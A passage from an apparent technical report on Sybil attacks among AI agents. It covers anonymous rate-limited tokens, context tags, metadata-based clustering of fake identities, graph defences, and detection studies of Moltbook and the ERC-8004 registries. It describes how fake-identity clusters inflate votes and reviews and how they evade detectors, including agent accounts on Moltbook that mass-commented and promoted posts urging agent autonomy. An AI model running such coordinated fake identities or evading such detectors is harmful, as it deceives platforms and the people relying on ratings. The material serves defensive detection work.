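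Rate-limited tokens can reveal a cheat without any authority. Along with the value for its number $i$, the agent shows a point on a line,

$$y = u + ar,$$

where $u$ stands for the principal's identity, $a$ is a secret slope that depends on $s$, $c$ and $i$, and $r$ is a random number from the service. A single point fits every possible $u$. An agent that exceeds the limit has to reuse some $i$, which gives the service another point on the same line. If the points are $(2, 13)$ and $(5, 22)$, the slope is 3 and the identity is 7. Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues (2025), in *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens*, credit the original constructions to work by Camenisch and others in 2005 and 2006.

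This method doesn't require trusting anyone with a key, but it only exposes those who exceed the limit. A seller who commits fraud with a single agent stays anonymous. The method can also expose innocent principals, since an agent that crashes and restarts from a backup might reuse a number.

### What a shared tag exposes

One objection to linking agents is that it helps services watch the people behind them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Anyone who could connect this person's agents would learn what the person wanted, what they could afford and which websites they had visited.

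Context tags prevent much of this, because the airline, the clinic and the recruitment site each see a different tag. But if one agent asks a travel site for flights and another asks it about wheelchair access, the shared tag shows the site that both requests are for the same customer. The site should therefore ask for a tag only when it is counting something, such as votes or reviews, and let agents search without one.

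Tags don't hide what an agent reveals in other ways, such as network addresses and payment cards, which can still connect visits to different sites. He and colleagues add that an agent that books appointments for one household identifies the household by what it does. With tags, this exposes all of the household's agents in the same context, rather than only the one making the bookings.

Someone who steals $s$ years later can also recompute its owner's tag for any context and find every review the owner has signed there. A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate $s$ from a single tag of the kind shown above. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues designed tokens that would stay unlinkable even against unlimited computing power, but these tokens cap the number of uses and don't link a principal's agents. A public archive of context tags needs either short contexts or a different kind of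 mathematics.

Businesses may also object because shared tags can reveal their plans. The developer who sends forty agents to buy adjoining plots would lose the benefit of using separate agents if all forty showed the sellers the same tag. A rival could work out the bakery's strategy by watching which offers carried tag 9. The marketplace can avoid this by keeping the tags to itself and publishing only the number of independent reviewers. It could also make each sale a separate context, which would still enforce a rule of one plot per customer. But the marketplace would still see the tags, and some marketplaces compete with their own sellers. If a cap is enough, a firm that doesn't trust the operator would be better off with one.

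Linking could also take away pseudonyms that people are entitled to. If all of Wikipedia were one context, a tag would connect an editor's main account with the unlinked account that the site allows for sensitive subjects. If each discussion were a separate context, tags would connect the two accounts only if the editor used both in the same discussion, which the site forbids.

Narrow contexts don't help people who can't get a credential. ai.rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) warns that such schemes would shut out security researchers, archive crawlers and users of the anonymity network Tor, because no issuer vouches for them. Mozilla answers that these visitors can still use CAPTCHAs or create an account, as they do today. They keep that access only while sites offer these alternatives, and software now solves CAPTCHAs more reliably than people do.

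### Who chooses the context

All these replies depend on narrow contexts, and the services that choose the contexts may prefer wide ones. Two shops that want to compare customers could both ask for tags in a context called "retail", and the tags would match. The principal's software has to refuse such requests, for instance by accepting only contexts that contain the requesting site's domain name. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) gives the example of a credential tied to one newspaper's website on one date, which the user chooses without the issuer seeing it. Adding a date makes tracking harder, but it erases bans and good reputations when the date passes.

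Some groups of sites have a good reason to share a context, because a spammer banned from one will try the next. In PACT, many sites can appoint the same moderator, and bad behaviour on one site then reduces access to all of them. Mozilla acknowledges that this risks centralisation, but notes that sites can already do this with shared accounts and that each site can choose another moderator. That choice does little to help users if most large sites have chosen the same one. Cloudflare, which already screens traffic for many websites, announced in June that it was developing PACT with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. In Austria, by contrast, a regulation defines the contexts, so people at least have a public text they can challenge.

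A context can also be too narrow. A marketplace could make itself look busier by changing its context every week, so that returning customers count as new ones. Each weekly figure would be correct, but adding them up would overstate the number of customers for the year. Anyone who relies on a count of principals therefore needs to know which context it covers.

### Spreading across contexts

An attacker can exploit the same separation that protects honest users. Suppose $m$ has one root and praises D on ten marketplaces. Each marketplace correctly counts one endorser, but a comparison site that adds up the totals reports ten. It can't correct the sum, because nothing in the ten tags shows that they share a root. Porcelli describes the same problem with website visitors, where adding up several sites' figures counts a person once for each site they visit.

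Spreading ratings across marketplaces also lowers the cost per rating of rented roots. If the twenty roots, rented for a total of $600, each rate D on ten marketplaces, the attacker pays $3 per rating. Caps have a similar weakness. Rescorla and Barnes note that two clients that visit different sites can work together to exceed their limits. Each lends the other an allowance that it wasn't going to use.

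*No Honor Among Crooks* (Kretzler and Li, 2025) proposes tokens that are risky to lend. Porcelli explains that a seller who helps a buyer use such a token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. This risk might deter a person with one valuable credential, but not someone who has already sold theirs outright.

The comparison site can get a correct total by defining a context, "reviews of D on any marketplace", and requiring every review to include a tag for that context. All ten of $m$'s reviews then have the same tag and count as one, or as none if D has that tag too. Honest reviewers lose little privacy, because the tag connects only what they wrote about D. But the marketplaces have to agree on the context before the reviews come in, and D must appear as the same agent on all of them.

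Even this doesn't cover an attacker who sells one false review to each of a hundred different agents. Each review belongs to a different context and carries a different tag, so the tags can't link the reviews to a common source. A context wide enough to connect them would also connect everything an honest reviewer has written. Without such a context, connecting the reviews requires evidence outside the tags, such as payments from the same account or a shared timetable.

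## How clusters of fake identities are inferred from metadata

Fake identities may share a funder, an address or a timetable even when no credential or tag connects them, because sharing saves the attacker money. Detection software searches a platform's records for pairs of identities that resemble each other more than coincidence would explain. It then links these pairs and groups the linked identities into clusters.

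Customers' deadlines also push an attacker's identities to act together. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) found that fake and hijacked accounts on Facebook and Instagram tended to act at about the same time. It suggests this is because attackers have a limited number of machines for a limited period, and buyers want a certain number of likes or followers by a certain day. In one example, 450 accounts advertising diet pills uploaded photos at matching times from a few IP addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded theirs at scattered times from many addresses.

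### Signals that a common controller leaves

| Signal | Why one controller may leave it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Registration burst | A script opens all the accounts in one go | A news story brings many newcomers at once |
| Name pattern | The script fills in a template | The platform suggests default names |
| Network address | The identities run on the same machines | Unrelated customers use one hosting company |
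| First funder | One account pays the first fees of all the others | An exchange sends money to thousands of customers |
| Activity times | One scheduler starts all the agents | The owners live in the same time zone |
| Shared targets | All the identities work on the same job | A popular product attracts many reviewers |
| Mutual endorsement | The identities build up one another's records | Business partners recommend one another |

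The first funder matters mainly on blockchains, where a new account can do little until someone sends it money for transaction fees. Platform operators can usually see network addresses as well, but outside researchers usually can't and have to work with names, times, targets and endorsements.

A platform can also look for suspicious accounts one at a time. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) compared 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts on the Chinese social network Renren. Users accepted 26% of the friend requests from the fake accounts and 79% of those from the genuine ones. A limit of 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fakes without flagging any genuine account. Checks like these help against spam, but they don't show which accounts have the same controller.

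### Comparing a pair with coincidence

Some signals, such as an identity's first funder, either match or don't. A match is stronger evidence when fewer identities share the value. On one day at Facebook, most network addresses served fewer than 100 users, but a few served more than 100,000, so sharing one of those few is almost no evidence that two accounts have the same operator.

Times, targets and endorsers come in sets, which rarely match exactly. A common measure for sets is the Jaccard similarity, the number of elements that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

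$$J(X_i,X_j)=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}.$$

A day has 144 ten-minute windows. Let $X_i$ be the windows in which agent $i$ was active. If $i$ was active in 12 windows and $j$ in 10, with 8 windows in common, then at least one of them was active in $12+10-8=14$ windows, and $J=8/14\approx0.57$. However, two unrelated agents that never stop working would be active in all 144 windows, giving $J=1$. The software therefore has to estimate how similar independent agents would be.

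Suppose that $j$ had picked its 10 windows at random. On average, only $12\times10/144\approx0.8$ of them would coincide with $i$'s windows, and the probability of eight or more coincidences is

$$\sum_{x=8}^{10}\frac{\binom{12}{x}\binom{132}{10-x}}{\binom{144}{10}}\approx 5.6\times10^{-9},$$

or about 1 in 180 million. But many agents are busiest during working hours. If both agents act only within the same eight hours, there are just 48 windows to choose from, and the probability rises to about 1 in 20,000. The records haven't changed, yet the coincidence is now almost 9,000 times as likely.

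Real activity is even less random, because an agent that works for an hour fills six windows in a row. A more realistic test compares $i$'s activity this week with $j$'s activity last week. This preserves both agents' usual hours but removes matches caused by one-time events. If the pair is much more similar within the same week than a week apart, shared habits are a poor explanation. The agents may still have reacted separately to the same event, especially if they use the same model and respond to news in the same way. The test can also miss a cluster that repeats the same timetable every week.

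Busy accounts coincide more often than quiet ones, so a fair comparison also needs accounts with similar activity levels. On discussion sites, the accounts that Kumar and colleagues identified as sharing an owner had written 699 posts on average, while other accounts had written 19. The researchers therefore compared these accounts with ordinary ones that had written about as many posts in the same discussions.

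### Fifty million pairs

A coincidence of 1 in 20,000 sounds rare, but the number of pairs is enormous. Among 10,000 agents there are

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2}=49{,}995{,}000$$

pairs, so about 2,500 pairs of independent agents would reach that level by chance. Suppose the platform is stricter and sets a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. It still gets about 500 false links. If 1,000 pairs really have a common controller and the software finds 80% of them, its precision, meaning the share of flags that are right, is

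$$\frac{800}{800+500}\approx 62\%.$$

More than a third of the flags are wrong, even though the software correctly clears 99.999% of unrelated pairs. For 99% precision, the platform could make only eight false links, or about one in six million pairs. Growth makes the problem worse because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of agents. With 100,000 agents and ten times as many linked pairs, the same software would produce 8,000 true links and 50,000 false ones, lowering precision to 14%.

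Doing the same calculation with odds shows how much evidence a link requires. Before the software runs, the odds that a given pair has a common controller are about 1 to 50,000. The software is 80,000 times as likely to flag a linked pair as an unlinked one (0.8 divided by 0.00001), so a flag raises the odds to 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 62%.

If 60% of linked pairs share a first funder but only one unlinked pair in 500 does, a match multiplies the odds that a pair is linked by 300, from 1.6:1 to 480:1. This multiplication is valid only if the funding and timing signals are independent among unlinked pairs. Two strangers who follow the same online tutorial on the same evening may fund their agents through the same exchange and start them at the same time. The shared funder then adds much less evidence beyond the shared timing than the factor of 300 suggests.

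A platform can estimate how many links are false without knowing who owns which identities. It repeats the whole procedure, this time comparing the two identities in each pair using records from a week apart. If this run produces 500 links and the original produced 1,300, roughly 500 of the 1,300 are probably coincidences. The estimate doesn't show which ones, so it is a reason to investigate the links before punishing anyone.

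### From links to groups

The simplest way to form groups, which Kumar and colleagues used, is to put all identities connected by a chain of links in the same group. A single false link can then merge two groups, but the size of a group is also evidence. The 1,000 linked pairs might come from one cluster of 45 identities, which contains 990 pairs. If the 500 false links are scattered at random, most of them join two agents that have no other link, and groups of ten or more hardly ever form by chance. A platform that discards smaller groups would keep the cluster of 45, along with four or five outsiders attached to it by false links. It could remove most of these outsiders by requiring each member to be linked to at least half of the others.

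This process also removes small clusters. If the 1,000 pairs came instead from 167 clusters of four identities, with six pairs each, the platform would discard them all, including A, B, C and D. False links may also be far from random. Links between customers of one hosting company, for example, can form a large and convincing group of innocent agents.

Cao and colleagues built a system along these lines, called SynchroTrap, and ran it at Facebook and Instagram. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair, so SynchroTrap compared only accounts that had used the same address or acted on the same target, such as a page or an app. Two actions matched if they happened within a set time of each other, such as an hour. Fixed hourly windows would have separated an action at 9:59 from one at 10:01. The system counted each pair's matches daily. Every week it added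 up the counts, calculated the Jaccard similarities, dropped pairs below a threshold and extracted the connected groups. Facebook's security team set a minimum group size of 200 because, in its experience, almost every account in groups above that size was malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 such groups, with more than two million accounts in total. Security specialists inspected random samples and confirmed 99% to 100% of the accounts, depending on the type of activity. Facebook's existing defences had caught only about 250,000 of the accounts, although those defences did not cover two of the five types of activity.

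Attackers had taken many of the accounts from real owners. Among the accounts the specialists reviewed for promoting malicious apps, attackers had taken over 64% through malware or deception, and 29% were fake. Banning the accounts would have punished the owners too, so Facebook required the accounts to pass a challenge such as a CAPTCHA. The system caught 5% to 15% of accounts a second time, because either the attacker or the rightful owner could pass. A CAPTCHA would be even less useful on a platform for agents, where the honest members are also software.

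### Where studies of human accounts got their labels

Many detectors, unlike SynchroTrap, learn from labeled examples. Kumar and colleagues labeled theirs with their address-and-timing rule, which required two accounts to appear together in the same discussion at least three times. They chose three because the linked accounts' posts were closest together in time and most alike in length at that setting.

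They then trained a classifier on activity, writing style and the reactions of other users. Given one account and two candidates, it picked the one with the same owner with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Deciding whether a single account had a partner anywhere was much harder, with an AUC of 0.68, so the relation between two accounts reveals more than either account alone. Linked accounts had voted on each other's posts 9.4 times on average, almost always positively, compared with 0.4 times for random pairs.

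The 0.91 figure probably overstates the classifier's performance. One of the classifier's features was how often two accounts commented in the same threads. The labelling rule had already selected accounts that met in the same discussions, so part of the score may reflect the rule itself. The rule also missed owners who used a separate address for each account, so missing them did not lower the classifier's score. Finally, half of the test pairs were true pairs, a far higher share than one in 50,000.

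Wikipedia has better labels, because its administrators hear arguments and can consult technical logs before they rule that accounts belong together. Raszewski and De Kock collected 23,610 of these investigations. Their model used only the title of each edited page and the short message in which the editor describes the change, not addresses or times. For each investigation, they trained it on the most active account's edits and tested whether it could recognise edits by the other accounts. The test is realistic because the model couldn't learn in advance how the owner had disguised the less active accounts.

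A few short messages are rarely enough to learn someone's style, so Raszewski and De Kock used meta-learning. They trained a model on thousands of past investigations so that it could adapt quickly to a new one. This raised the model's AUC from 0.68 to 0.79. It found 71% of the sockpuppets' edits with a precision of 69%.

However, sockpuppets had made about a third of the edits in the test, and the model wrongly flagged roughly one honest edit in six. If sockpuppets made only one edit in a hundred, only about 4% of the edits it flagged would be theirs. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the model can't replace human investigators but could help them decide which accounts to examine. Wikipedia's labels are also incomplete, because administrators can confirm only sockpuppets that somebody has suspected.

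### Fakes with few honest friends

Some defences use the connections between identities rather than their similarity. An attacker can link fakes to one another at will, but must deceive a person to link one to an honest user. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) starts from a network in which two identities are linked if their owners know each other and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. A link between an honest user and a fake is called an *attack edge*. However many fakes the attacker creates, they connect to the honest part of the network only through attack edges, which form a bottleneck.

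SybilGuard uses random routes to detect the bottleneck between honest users and fake identities. Each participant decides in advance which link a route will leave by, based on the link it arrived by. Every identity sends out a route of $w$ steps, and an honest user accepts a stranger if their routes meet. In a well-connected network, the routes of two honest users will very probably meet.

A fake's route has to cross an attack edge first. The rules are fixed, so all routes that cross the same attack edge then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Participants along the path register just one identity for each number of steps, so one attack edge lets in at most $w$ fakes.

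In a simulated network of a million honest users, $w$ was about 2,000, so an attacker with 500 attack edges could create as many fakes as there were honest users. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long route with many short ones and reduced the number of fakes per attack edge to about ten. To match the number of honest users, the attacker would then need to win the trust of honest users nearly 100,000 times.

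These guarantees require the honest part of the network to have no bottlenecks of its own. It must be *fast mixing*, meaning that a random walk soon becomes equally likely to end on any link. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough on two social networks and on DBLP, a database of scientific co-authors. But Yang and colleagues cite a later finding by Mohaisen and others that networks of strong real-world trust, including DBLP, do not mix fast. *SoK*, a review of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, likewise concludes that honest users form tight communities with relatively few links between them. So a small town whose residents mostly know one another can look much like a group of fakes.

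The other assumption, that attack edges are scarce, failed badly on Renren. Yang and colleagues studied about 660,000 fake accounts there, and more than 70% of them had no link to any other fake. The fakes had befriended popular users, who are more willing to accept strangers, so there was no separate region of fakes to cut off. The researchers uncovered the collusion by looking at which blog posts the accounts promoted and when.

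Alvisi and colleagues tested how many attack edges it takes to hide a region of fakes. They measured the bottleneck by its *conductance*, the number of links leaving a group divided by the sum of its members' links. They took the friendships of 63,392 Facebook users in New Orleans and made an exact copy to serve as the fakes. The fakes then sent as many friend requests as there were friendships in the original, about 13 each. When honest users accepted 1% of the requests, the lowest conductance in the network fell from 0.020 to 0.005, which could expose the attack. When they accepted 10%, less than the 26% that Renren's users had accepted, the lowest conductance was 0.020, the same as before the attack.

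A trust network can still be useful as one of several signals. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank, another graph-based method, on Facebook's friendships. Of the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught promoting apps, SybilRank placed 80% in the least trusted quarter of users. Some accounts that uploaded spam photos ranked high, presumably because the attackers had hijacked the accounts of well-connected people.

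Alvisi and colleagues recommend the more modest goal of giving each honest user a ranked list of trustworthy identities instead of a verdict on everyone. That would suit a bakery's agent looking for a few reliable suppliers, but it would not make a vote fair, because honest participants far from the starting point may never appear on the list. It also requires links that are hard to get. If agents endorse one another automatically, an attacker can collect attack edges simply by requesting endorsements.

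### An endorser rule for agents

Kroehl (2026), in *From Specification to Deployment*, describes a rule for endorsements at MolTrust, a company that gives agents trust scores from 0 to 100. Let $E_i$ be the set of identities that have endorsed agent $i$. If $J(E_i,E_j)$ exceeds 0.8 for some other agent $j$, then $i$ loses

$$10 \times J(E_i,E_j)\times|E_i|$$

points. Two agents with four endorsers each, three of them in common, have a similarity of $3/5=0.6$ and lose nothing. If all four endorsers are the same, each agent loses 40 points, so a score of 65 drops to 25.

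This rule suits a fixed team of endorsers that sells praise to one customer after another, but it doesn't catch A, B, C and D. If A, B and C endorse only D, no other agent has the same endorsers as D, so the rule finds no match. If all four endorse one another, A's endorsers are B, C and D, while B's are A, C and D, which gives a similarity of $2/4=0.5$. Because agents don't endorse themselves, the similarity in a group of $n$ agents that all endorse one another is $(n-2)/n$, and the rule applies only if the group has at least eleven members.

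The rule can also penalize honest newcomers. Two agents whose only endorser is the same early customer have a similarity of 1, so each loses 10 points. When Kroehl wrote, the registry had 54 agents and 57 endorsements, so very small sets of endorsers must have been common.

MolTrust also reduces an agent's score to zero if its endorsements come from fewer than three fields, such as shopping, travel and sports. A, B, C and D would all score zero if they worked in a single field, but so would an honest specialist. Kroehl had neither observed nor simulated a Sybil attack on the registry, and planned to test other thresholds once the registry had more than 200 agents. It is not yet known how often the 0.8 threshold catches a real cluster or penalises an innocent pair.

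### Scoring a detector without ground truth

Operators of a live platform rarely have ground truth about who controls which identities, but they can still estimate precision by investigating a random sample of the flagged identities. If reviewers check 300 and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a detector with a 1% error rate would produce a sample with no mistakes only about 5% of the time.

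The reviewers need evidence that the software didn't use, since someone who sees only the matching timetables behind a flag will tend to agree with it. On Renren, volunteers looked at photos, messages and email addresses. Kumar and colleagues checked their labels in a similar way, by comparing the part of each email address before the @ sign, which their rule had ignored. It was 50% more similar in linked pairs than in random ones, which suggests that many of the links were real but doesn't show how many were wrong.

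Recall, the share of real clusters that a detector finds, is harder to measure because nobody can sample clusters they don't know about. SynchroTrap could have been 99% precise and still have missed most of Facebook's malicious accounts. A platform can plant fake clusters and count how many the detector finds, or researchers can add a simulated attack to real data, as Alvisi and colleagues did. Both methods measure recall only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

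A platform can also test its detection software on openly declared clusters. For the firm with 500 agents, it can hide the declaration from the software and see whether the software still groups the agents. The firm did not try to disguise them, so software that misses this cluster will probably do no better against fraud. Credentials can help reveal the opposite error, grouping unrelated agents, because the platform can investigate any group that contains agents of different verified companies.

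Comparing the results of two detectors can indicate how many clusters both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose a detector that uses timing finds 300 clusters, one that uses funding finds 200, and 120 clusters appear on both lists. The timing detector found 120 of the funding detector's 200 clusters, or 60%. If the two detectors are independent, the timing detector probably found about 60% of all clusters, which puts the total at about 500. Together the detectors found 380 different clusters, so they both missed about 120.

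An attacker who is careless about timing is often careless about funding too, so the lists overlap more than independent ones would, and the true total is higher than 500. Cao and colleagues might have made such an estimate by comparing SynchroTrap with Facebook's older defences, but confidentiality prevented them from publishing how many accounts each older defence had caught.

A detector's score also depends on what the testers count. On a platform with one cluster of 100 fake identities and 100 clusters of four, the large cluster contains 4,950 pairs of identities and the small ones contain 600 altogether. A detector that finds only the large cluster has found 89% of the linked pairs, 20% of the fake identities and 1% of the clusters. For a vote, the share of identities is the most useful figure, since each identity casts one vote. The share of clusters matters more for a review site,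 because three false endorsements can be enough to make a newcomer trust D.

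## What detection has found on Moltbook and in the ERC-8004 registries

Researchers have tried these methods on two systems for agents, both of which started in January 2026. Moltbook is a social network, and ERC-8004 is a set of public registries where agents list themselves and collect ratings. Neither system has a published record of who controls which identities. The closest thing to one is Moltbook's own list of owners, which Wiz saw.

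### Moltbook's list of owners

Only agents are supposed to post on Moltbook. Most run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes each agent on a schedule to read, post and comment. For Moltbook, these sessions are at least four hours apart. Human owners write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules. At the end of January, Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner.

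A few owners may account for much of that average, because a single script could register any number of agents. Most registered agents never posted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counted 55,932 agents that posted or commented in the first two weeks and found 18,651 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) listed as owners, an average of at most about three active agents per owner.

The number of owners doesn't equal the number of principals either. About 31% of the owner accounts that Li examined had no followers, and another 7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated registration, so some people may have appeared as several owners. On the other hand, the agents' records included a token for claiming ownership, so some of the 1.5 million agents may never have had a listed owner.

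Many of these agents had openly identified owners. Moltbook displayed owners' X handles on profiles, so a reader could sometimes see that two agents had the same owner, but Moltbook still counted their votes separately. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) recorded a post with 730,718 upvotes, 43 times the number of owners. Another post contained working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, so a person could inflate a score without extra identities.

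Until 1 February, anyone could also take over any agent with its exposed key, so an agent's controller may not always have been its owner. Wiz deleted the data after helping to fix the flaw, which protected the owners' privacy but prevented other researchers from scoring their detectors against the list.

### Three estimates from outside

Outside researchers had to work from public posts and profiles. Their estimates range from 14% of agents, by Zhang and colleagues, to 66%, in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). Lu, Meng and colleagues wanted to remove puppet accounts before studying how agents interact.

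| Study | Agents | Data until | Rule | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,270 | 5 February | At least one of four signals | 13.7% |
| Li | 22,020 | 5 February | Same base name as at least two other agents | 31.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | 174,458 | March | At least one of four signals | 66.1% |

The highest figure is partly due to the longer period, since an agent that is active for weeks has more chances to trigger a signal. The three rules also measure different things, as a breakdown by signal shows.

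| Signal | Study | Flagged | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more posts in a row, less than a second apart | Lu and colleagues | 98,504 agents | Automated posting |
| Nearly identical posts, by one agent or several | Lu and colleagues | 80,960 agents | Repetition |
| More than 847 posts in three months | Lu and colleagues | 410 agents | Heavy use |
| More than ten agents in one thread within five seconds | Lu and colleagues | 27 agents | Possible coordination |
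| Replies to the agent's own posts | Zhang and colleagues | 1,183 agents | Nothing about other agents |
| Activity in the same ten-minute windows | Zhang and colleagues | 160 pairs | Coordination or a shared scheduler |
| Same name with different numbers | Zhang and colleagues | 301 groups | Probably one script |
| Same name after removing numbers and common endings | Li | 6,823 agents | One script or a popular name |

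Rapid or repeated posts account for at least 99.6% of the agents that Lu and colleagues flagged. Posts less than a second apart would identify a bot on a site for humans, but they reveal very little on Moltbook, where every participant is supposed to be software. Only the test for agents posting together in one thread always compares different agents, and it flagged 27 of 174,458 agents. Requiring two signals lowers the total to 37.0%, but a single agent can meet both by rapidly repeating the same post. Requiring three signals leaves 32 agents.

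Lu and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen flagged accounts and judged 94% of the flags correct. Sampling error alone puts the true figure between about 90% and 97%. Without ownership records, though, an inspector can confirm repetition much more easily than shared control, so the 94% is better evidence of automation than of common control. They did not estimate recall, because no labelled list exists for the platform. They treat 66.1% as a lower bound on the share of puppets, since their duplicate test misses paraphrased text, but as an estimate of the share of agents in Sybil clusters, 66.1% could just as easily be far too high.

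The two studies that used names agree on the obvious cases but differ on small groups. Both found a large family called "coalition_node", with 167 members in Li's data and 141 in Zhang and colleagues' data. Li removed trailing numbers and endings such as "bot", "ai" and "agent", then counted any three or more agents whose remaining names matched as a batch. This rule would group agents called Atlas, AtlasBot and Atlas2 even if they belonged to three strangers. The average batch had fewer than five members, and one of the largest, with 125, shared nothing more distinctive than the name "Gpt".

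The 13.7% includes 1,183 agents that replied to their own posts. An agent that does this may be badly configured, but its self-replies don't show who controls any other agent. Without that signal, between 9.4% and 13.7% of agents would still be flagged, depending on how many of the 1,183 also showed another signal.

Identical text can mislead too. Zhang and colleagues describe the largest coordinated operation on the site as 2,411 copies of one short post under 136 names. The post was a command to create units of a crypto token called CLAW, and its format was fixed, so even agents with independent owners would have had to post the same text to get the token. The most active crypto posters had names like currylai and CucumberYCC, which don't look like the output of one script. One party may still have run many of the 136 accounts, but the matching text is weak evidence of that.

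Their best-matched pair is more convincing. VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness were both active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute windows in which either was active. Two equally active agents that picked their windows at random would have shared about three of the 1,296 windows in the nine days. Neither their names nor copied text would have connected them. But a hosting company that starts its customers' agents at the same times could produce the same match.

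Sometimes the volume of posts is enough to show that somebody is running a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the research firm 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts and identifies two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. If all 39,500 accounts had posted once every four hours, evenly spread, the site would have received about 165 posts a minute. Moltbook already required a CAPTCHA before each post, but people could solve it by hand or have a language model solve it.

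### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The most detailed case on Moltbook concerns four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 comments, which was 32.4% of those Li had collected up to 5 February. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the four accounts' share is 28%. Li could read the timestamps of 118,455 of the comments, and 118,199 of these were from 5 February. On average, each account commented about every three seconds that day.

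Li infers that the accounts are under common control mainly from the short time between their comments. On 877 occasions, at least two of them commented on the same post, with a median gap of 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. A script that works through a list of posts and switches accounts would produce this pattern. The accounts also chose similar posts. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters. They commented an average of 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

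Independent scripts could also produce short gaps if each answered the newest posts. Zhang and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first comment was only 16 seconds. Measuring the gaps between these four accounts and other fast commenters would be a useful check, but Li does not report doing so. One such commenter, ClaudeOpenBot, wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours on the same day.

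Other evidence does point to a connection. According to Zhang and colleagues, SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site. All three posts urged agents towards autonomy, and each had more than 585,000 points.

A detector that looked only for copied text would probably have missed all four accounts. Li represented the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the comments were. Comments from the same account in the group had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for ordinary commenters, so the supposed bot farm wrote more varied text. Comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as those from the same account. That would fit a single pool of varied prompts feeding all four, but Li concedes that there may have been several operators.

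Li reports that the 12-second gap then disappeared and the accounts began sending comments in batches, with median gaps of 0.1 seconds or less, before they almost stopped. The figures may not be comparable, because the 12 seconds separated different accounts on one post, while the later figure seems to describe gaps between successive comments in general, which are short anyway for an account that comments every three seconds.

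The four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% in the period up to 10 February. Part of this fall may come from how Li collected the data. Li aimed to collect every comment up to 5 February, but afterwards favoured posts with at least 20 comments. The four accounts specialised in new posts that few others had noticed, so the later sample could have missed them even if they had carried on. Li's abstract links the fall to a platform intervention, but the paper does not describe one.

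One controller remains the likeliest explanation for the shared day, targets and themes. But nobody has confirmed it from ownership records.

Li also used timing to separate agents that follow their schedule from agents that people prompt by hand. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. A value below 0.5 counts as regular and a value above 1 as irregular. The main test of this method is a shutdown after the security breach, when Moltbook cancelled every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents.

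The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened next. In one passage, irregular agents returned first because people had to reconnect them, and they made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours. In another, regular agents needed no reconnecting, so they resumed before human owners re-engaged, and their share reached 47.9% over the first three days. The percentages could both be correct, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. Li presents both accounts as support for the same method.

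The shutdown dates are also inconsistent. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, but that interval is 68 hours. A start one day later would give 44. In either case, the site should have been offline on 2 February, yet the data include 101 comments from the four accounts on that day. Li finished the study in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain, so its timing results need an independent check before anyone uses them to build a detector.

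### How ERC-8004 records identities and ratings

The ERC-8004 registries are easier to study than Moltbook because everything written to them is public and permanent. They run on Ethereum and, since early February, on two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Xiong and colleagues collected every entry up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token. Whoever holds the token, at an address controlled by a key pair, owns the agent. The owner can name a wallet for payments and link to a file that describes the agent's services. Anyone can register an agent for a transaction fee. If the owner sells the token, the agent gets a new principal but keeps its ratings. Most entries are placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at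 least one service.

Counting addresses is a poor way to count principals in these registries. On Ethereum, the top 1% of owners' addresses hold 58.5% of the agents, but large holders may be registering agents for other people. On Base, for example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. On BSC, the top 1% hold only 12.1%, but ownership may be more concentrated than it looks. 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, share an identical description of an AI trading agent. They could belong to thousands of customers who used one template, or to one party with thousands of addresses.

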